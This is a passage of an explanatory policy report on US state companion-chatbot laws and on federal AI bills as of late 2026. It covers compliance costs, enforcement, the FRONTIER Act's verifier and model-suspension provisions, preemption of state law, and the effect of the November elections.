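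The company still decides which threats are credible and imminent, and still doesn't need a person to review them. If it later learns from the conversations that he has seriously harmed himself, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. The default time limit could cause a problem if he reaches his hour during the crisis, because the provision has no exception for such a conversation.

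If the company fails in these duties, public prosecutors can sue. The boy, or a parent on his behalf, can also sue over actual harm. According to the paper's summary, families can bring cases over crisis referrals, parental notice, default settings and harmful outputs. The summary does not list missing risk assessments or audits, so enforcing those duties may be up to prosecutors.

### Which duties cost money

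Once a company has written the notices, showing them costs almost nothing. Publishing a protocol, warning that a chatbot may not suit minors, and displaying a hotline number are similarly inexpensive. Detecting which users need the hotline costs more, but the largest companies already ran classifiers for this before SB 243 took effect, so for them the law mainly makes it harder to stop running them. A small companion app without a detection system would have to buy or build one.

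The newer laws require more safety investment. Oregon's protocol requires clinical expertise. Companies may have to retrain their models and test them in long conversations to comply with the limits on manipulation in Washington, Oregon and New York. Adam's Law adds risk assessments, parental controls and audits, and from 2028 it requires companies to test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. The time limits also reduce use. Under the default setting, a child who now chats for three hours a day would lose an hour a day.

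The California State Assembly's *SB 1119* records an objection from the American Innovators Network, an industry group, that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups. Operators can reduce auditing costs by using one audit for comparable chatbots.

A company can avoid most of these costs by excluding minors, since the law then mainly requires it to check ages and explain how it does so. Some small operators will probably do this, and minors would then lose access to some chatbots, as Newsom feared would happen more widely under AB 1064. OpenAI had less to lose by supporting Adam's Law because it had already built parental controls and age prediction.

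### Enforcement and effects so far

New York has the oldest companion chatbot law, but its attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case under it by early December 2026. No court appears to have awarded damages under SB 243 either. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October relied on general consumer protection laws, according to Levy. Those laws already covered the company's conduct and statements from before any chatbot statute took effect, so the states had little need to wait for the new ones.

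There is also no good evidence yet on whether the laws protect users. California's first referral counts are due in 2027, and they will be hard to interpret. A company's count could rise because more of its users are in distress, because it has more users, or because it has made its classifier more sensitive. If most alarms are false, as in the earlier example of a classifier for suicidal users, the counts will mainly measure false alarms. They also will not show whether anyone called the hotline.

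From January 2027, Washington will require reminders for minors every hour, and neighboring Oregon every three hours. If companies follow each state's minimum, researchers could compare how long teenagers in the two states keep chatting, though other differences between the laws would complicate the result. The comparison will be impossible if companies send every minor the hourly reminder.

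## What would the federal bills require?

Members of Congress have proposed federal versions of many of these state duties, along with new rules for frontier developers. None of the main bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

### Bills on chatbots

Senators introduced three of the main chatbot bills in September and October 2025. The strictest is the GUARD Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. As introduced, it would bar everyone under 18 from AI companions and require companies to check the age of every chatbot user.

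| | GUARD Act | CHAT Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Hawley and Blumenthal | Jon Husted (Republican) | Dick Durbin (Democrat) and Hawley |
| Main duties | Remind users every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human | Hourly reminders, crisis referrals, alerts to parents about suicidal conversations | Design AI products with reasonable care and warn of their dangers |
| Age rules | Reliable age checks for all users, no companions for minors | Age checks, and a parent's consent before a minor uses a companion | No age limit |
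| Enforcers | US and state attorneys general | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | Injured people, US and state attorneys general |
| Penalties | Up to $100,000 per violation, with criminal fines for some chatbots | Civil penalties under the Commission's existing powers | Mainly damages |

The GUARD Act would close a gap in California's SB 243, which protects minors only if the company knows their age. But to identify minors, companies would have to collect proof of age from adults too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the bill for this reason, while parents who blame chatbots for harm to their children have campaigned for it. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a technology think tank paper, argues that age verification and blanket bans were already ineffective for social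 media. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

The AI LEAD Act would instead treat AI systems as products under federal liability law. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, so families suing a chatbot company now have to persuade the court that it does before they can win on the facts. The bill would settle that question in their favor. Each company would still choose its own safeguards, but would have to defend them to a jury if they failed.

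By the summer of 2026, Congress had moved on to newer proposals. The House approved a children's online safety package by a wide margin on June 29, but differences with the Senate's versions left its future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own on chatbots and addictive design. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

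Senators were also still introducing bills. The SAFE KIDS Act, from Republican John Curtis and Democrat Adam Schiff, addresses children's emotional dependence on chatbots (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). In July, Husted and Democrat Andy Kim introduced a bill that would require parental safeguards and forbid chatbots to encourage self-harm or have romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). Parental controls are less divisive than bans, but EFF's Mullin objects that another bill, the CHATBOT Act, would impose a single approach on all parents (*The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, 2026).

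### Who gets to make the rules

Federal bills on frontier AI also raise the question of whether states may keep their own laws. Congress can displace some or all state law on a subject, which is called preemption. Suppose a state gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and Congress passes a law giving them 30. The state can keep its 15-day deadline if the federal law is a floor, meaning a minimum standard that states may exceed, but developers there get 30 days if it is a ceiling. If Congress instead cancels the state's deadline without setting its own, they never have to report.

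Congress came close to the last of these in 2025. That May, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI, as part of a large tax and spending bill. The bill included no federal safety rules to replace those laws. Senators tried shortening the moratorium to five years and tying it to federal funding, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. An attempt that autumn to add preemption to the annual defense bill also failed.

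President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law by decree, so the order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed the president's advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws but leave child safety laws alone.

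States kept legislating after the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and most of the state chatbot laws followed in 2026. The order may have discouraged some bills, but nobody can count the bills legislators decided not to introduce.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Unlike the moratorium, the preemption proposals of 2026 included federal duties. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks. Violating the bill's safety requirements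 would have carried penalties of up to $1 million a day.

The draft federal bill would have overridden frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, as well as a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the "current floor" on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

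Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the parts on frontier models and introduced them in July as the FRONTIER Act. The text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers by size and adds duties at each level:

| Developer | Threshold | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents |
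| Large frontier | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimums, hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Admit a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

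A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the federal minimums for safety frameworks, whereas SB 53 lets each company set its own standard. The auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its framework. The licensed verifier would judge whether a very large developer's precautions were good enough, and could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

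Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and they could lose their licenses if models they approved turned out to be unsafe. But each developer would hire its own verifier, and the experiment with Gujarat's factory auditors exposed the weakness of that arrangement. The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so their main incentive to be rigorous would be the fear of losing a license.

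The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, renewable if the Secretary made a new finding. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, or up to $450 million over a 45-day provisional order. Willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

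Anthropic asked for this kind of process after the government forced it to withdraw Fable 5. The Secretary would normally have to give a company notice and a chance to fix the problem first. Every order would have to describe the danger and the conditions for ending the restriction. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

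These protections have limits. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The government could therefore shut down a model for as long as Fable 5 was unavailable, which was less than three weeks, without a judge ever considering whether the danger was real. An administration could also avoid the process by giving a different reason for the shutdown, such as the export of sensitive technology.

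The FRONTIER Act was well received by people who work on AI policy. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he thought passing it would be hard. Rep. Lori Trahan's office included his comment in *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill that leaves out critics and quotes no frontier developer.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23 and was still listed as pending there in the autumn, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Targeted News Service reported that on November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow. The updated version's treatment of state laws will matter most to the groups that opposed the June draft, and House plans that month leaned toward letting states keep stronger laws.

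### The Senate's attempts

In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a broader requirement, a duty of care that would have obliged developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Their draft would have let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could have challenged that decision in federal court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes these terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and other people close to the talks.

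The negotiators were Republican leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not settled how much power the government should have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

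Other senators tried to pass bills without a full debate, which the Senate allows only if nobody objects. On September 29, one senator blocked a bill that would have made government review of advanced models mandatory. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Republicans stopped two such attempts to pass AI safety bills that month. Democrat Mark Warner, who sponsored one of the blocked bills, promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

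Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed mandatory testing a year earlier, in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Developers of advanced models would have had to take part in an Energy Department testing program before release or pay at least $1 million a day. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI legislation in mid-September 2026. Republican John Kennedy was preparing a bill to require a kill switch. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect any of these bills to move.

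The most drastic proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. Reason magazine argued in November that the wording would make some of today's AI illegal.

### How a federal law could lower the legal minimum

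A federal safety law can leave some companies with fewer duties than they have now. The 2025 moratorium would have reduced their duties explicitly, and the FRONTIER Act could do so through its timing.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office states that the preemption clause targets laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. The clause has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would then have a year before they needed a federal safety framework. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, California might lose the power to enforce its framework rules that day, but the federal ones would not begin until March 1, 2028. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, asked the sponsors not to displace state laws until the federal replacements are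 ready.

The clause might not override SB 53. It forbids states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a court might decide that a duty already in force is not new. SB 53 would then still apply, and companies would face both sets of rules, which the sponsors wanted to prevent.

Because the FRONTIER Act and SB 53 set different thresholds, the federal bill could permanently lower the minimum safety requirements for some developers. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent $800 million on AI development over three years must publish and follow a safety framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would fall below the $1 billion spending threshold for that duty, and California could no longer impose its own. Conversely, a developer with $100 million in annual revenue and $4 billion in spending is exempt from SB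 53's heaviest duties but would be subject to the federal ones. Companies of the second kind are probably more common, because new AI laboratories tend to spend heavily long before they earn much. The Under Secretary could raise the federal thresholds later but could not lower them.

For most large developers, the FRONTIER Act would raise the legal minimum once it was fully in force. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so violating a framework for 30 days could cost $30 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

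The bill also preempts much less than the June draft did. It would displace state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, but it expressly preserves state laws protecting minors, so Adam's Law would stay in force. General laws that do not target AI developers would also stay in force, including the two that California is using against OpenAI. The June draft's distinction between developing a model and using it would have been harder to apply to chatbots. For example, Washington State's ban on manipulating children regulates what a chatbot says to its users, but a company may have to retrain the model to comply.

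The FRONTIER Act goes further than the draft in one respect, because its preemption never expires. The draft would have let states legislate again after three years. If Congress passed the Act and then neglected to update it, states could not fill the gap on the subjects it covers.

### Which bills would make companies spend more?

Some of these bills would mostly make companies publish documents, while others would make them pay for tests, staff or safeguards.

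| Proposal | Main effect on a developer |
|---|---|
| Senate disclosure bill, September 2026 | Disclosure |
| Great American AI Act draft | Mostly disclosure and audits |
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure for smaller frontier developers, and also safety spending for larger ones |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Safety spending, and delayed release if the government blocks a model |
| GUARD Act and CHAT Act | Spending on age checks and monitoring, and fewer young users |
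| AI LEAD Act | Spending to avoid liability, with the amount left to the company |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | An end to some research |

The disclosure bill would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce reporting requirements for certain AI companies, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. A company with a weak safety program could comply with a law like this by describing the program accurately. None of the bills appears to require a minimum budget or share of computing power for safety.

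The spending that the FRONTIER Act would require from companies depends on its standard for verifiers. A very large developer's precautions would have to be adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, a $1 billion safeguard would prevent $10 billion of expected damage. If the model's expected benefits are $15 billion, it would meet the standard without the safeguard.

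Under a duty of care, by contrast, a company that skipped the safeguard would probably have breached its duty, however useful the model was. Courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent, and here the safeguard costs $1 billion and the likely harm is $10 billion. The Senate never published its draft, so the draft's exact standard is unknown. Under the FRONTIER Act, regulators could also require cost-effective safeguards in their minimum rules for frameworks, but the bill does not oblige them to.

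### Arguments over a federal law

Opponents of regulation argue that compliance takes money and staff away from improving products. The largest developers can absorb the cost. For a company that has spent $10 billion on AI development over three years, a $50 million yearly assessment would add 1.5% to that spending. The FRONTIER Act would not apply to most startups, since few train a model above its computing threshold. Cost is a more serious objection to the chatbot bills, because a small companion app would need age checks just as a large one would.

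The cost argument can also support a federal law. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August 2026 and warned of a patchwork that complicates compliance without protecting children. A single national rule would cost less to follow, but states could reply that a weak one would save money mainly by requiring little.

**Competition with China.** If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the United States could lose its lead and have less influence over how the technology develops. This is a strong objection to a ban on superintelligence that applies in only one country, and a fairly strong one to long delays before release. It is much weaker against audits and incident reports, which need not delay a model's release. Some safety duties would protect the lead. For example, the FRONTIER Act's frameworks must cover the security of model weights, which a foreign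 government could steal to benefit from the research without paying for it. Foreign developers that do business in the United States would also be covered, though American officials would find it hard to inspect laboratories in China.

Supporters of private oversight doubt that Congress can keep technical rules current. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argued that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". To address this, the FRONTIER Act would leave the technical methods to verifiers and let regulators update the minimum standards every year.

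This would move the problem to an agency and only partly solve it. Before licensing a verifier, the Under Secretary would have to find that its methods are adequate to ensure an acceptable level of risk, and judging that takes much the same expertise that Congress lacks. The office would also have only 180 days to write the licensing rules. But an agency can correct its mistakes faster than Congress can.

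**Industry influence.** Companies with the most at stake will try to shape any law. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that as states wrote chatbot rules in 2026, technology companies sought wording that would exempt some of their main products. Influence over a federal law that preempted state rules would be more valuable, since one exemption could apply in all 50 states.

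McQue's reporting also shows that leaving regulation to the states does not keep lobbyists out. Legislators need information that only developers have, so the practical protection is to look at what a bill requires and who benefits. The FRONTIER Act has some provisions that large developers should like, such as preemption without an expiry date and the right to redact trade secrets. But it also gives the government power to suspend their models, which a bill written for their convenience would be unlikely to do.

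### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. They will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers were a major consideration for them.

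The new majority can schedule votes on bills that stalled under Republican leaders, and Cruz will no longer chair the committee that handles much of this legislation. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and up to 290 in the House. A law he opposes is therefore unlikely before 2029 unless many Republicans break with him. He might sign a bill that preempts state laws, which gives both parties something to trade. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

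Congress can investigate AI companies without the president's approval or a new law. From January 3, Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists AI companies among the subjects lawmakers have promised to pursue. Committees could demand the budgets, staffing records and internal warnings that developers have so far kept private to find out how much each company spends on safety.
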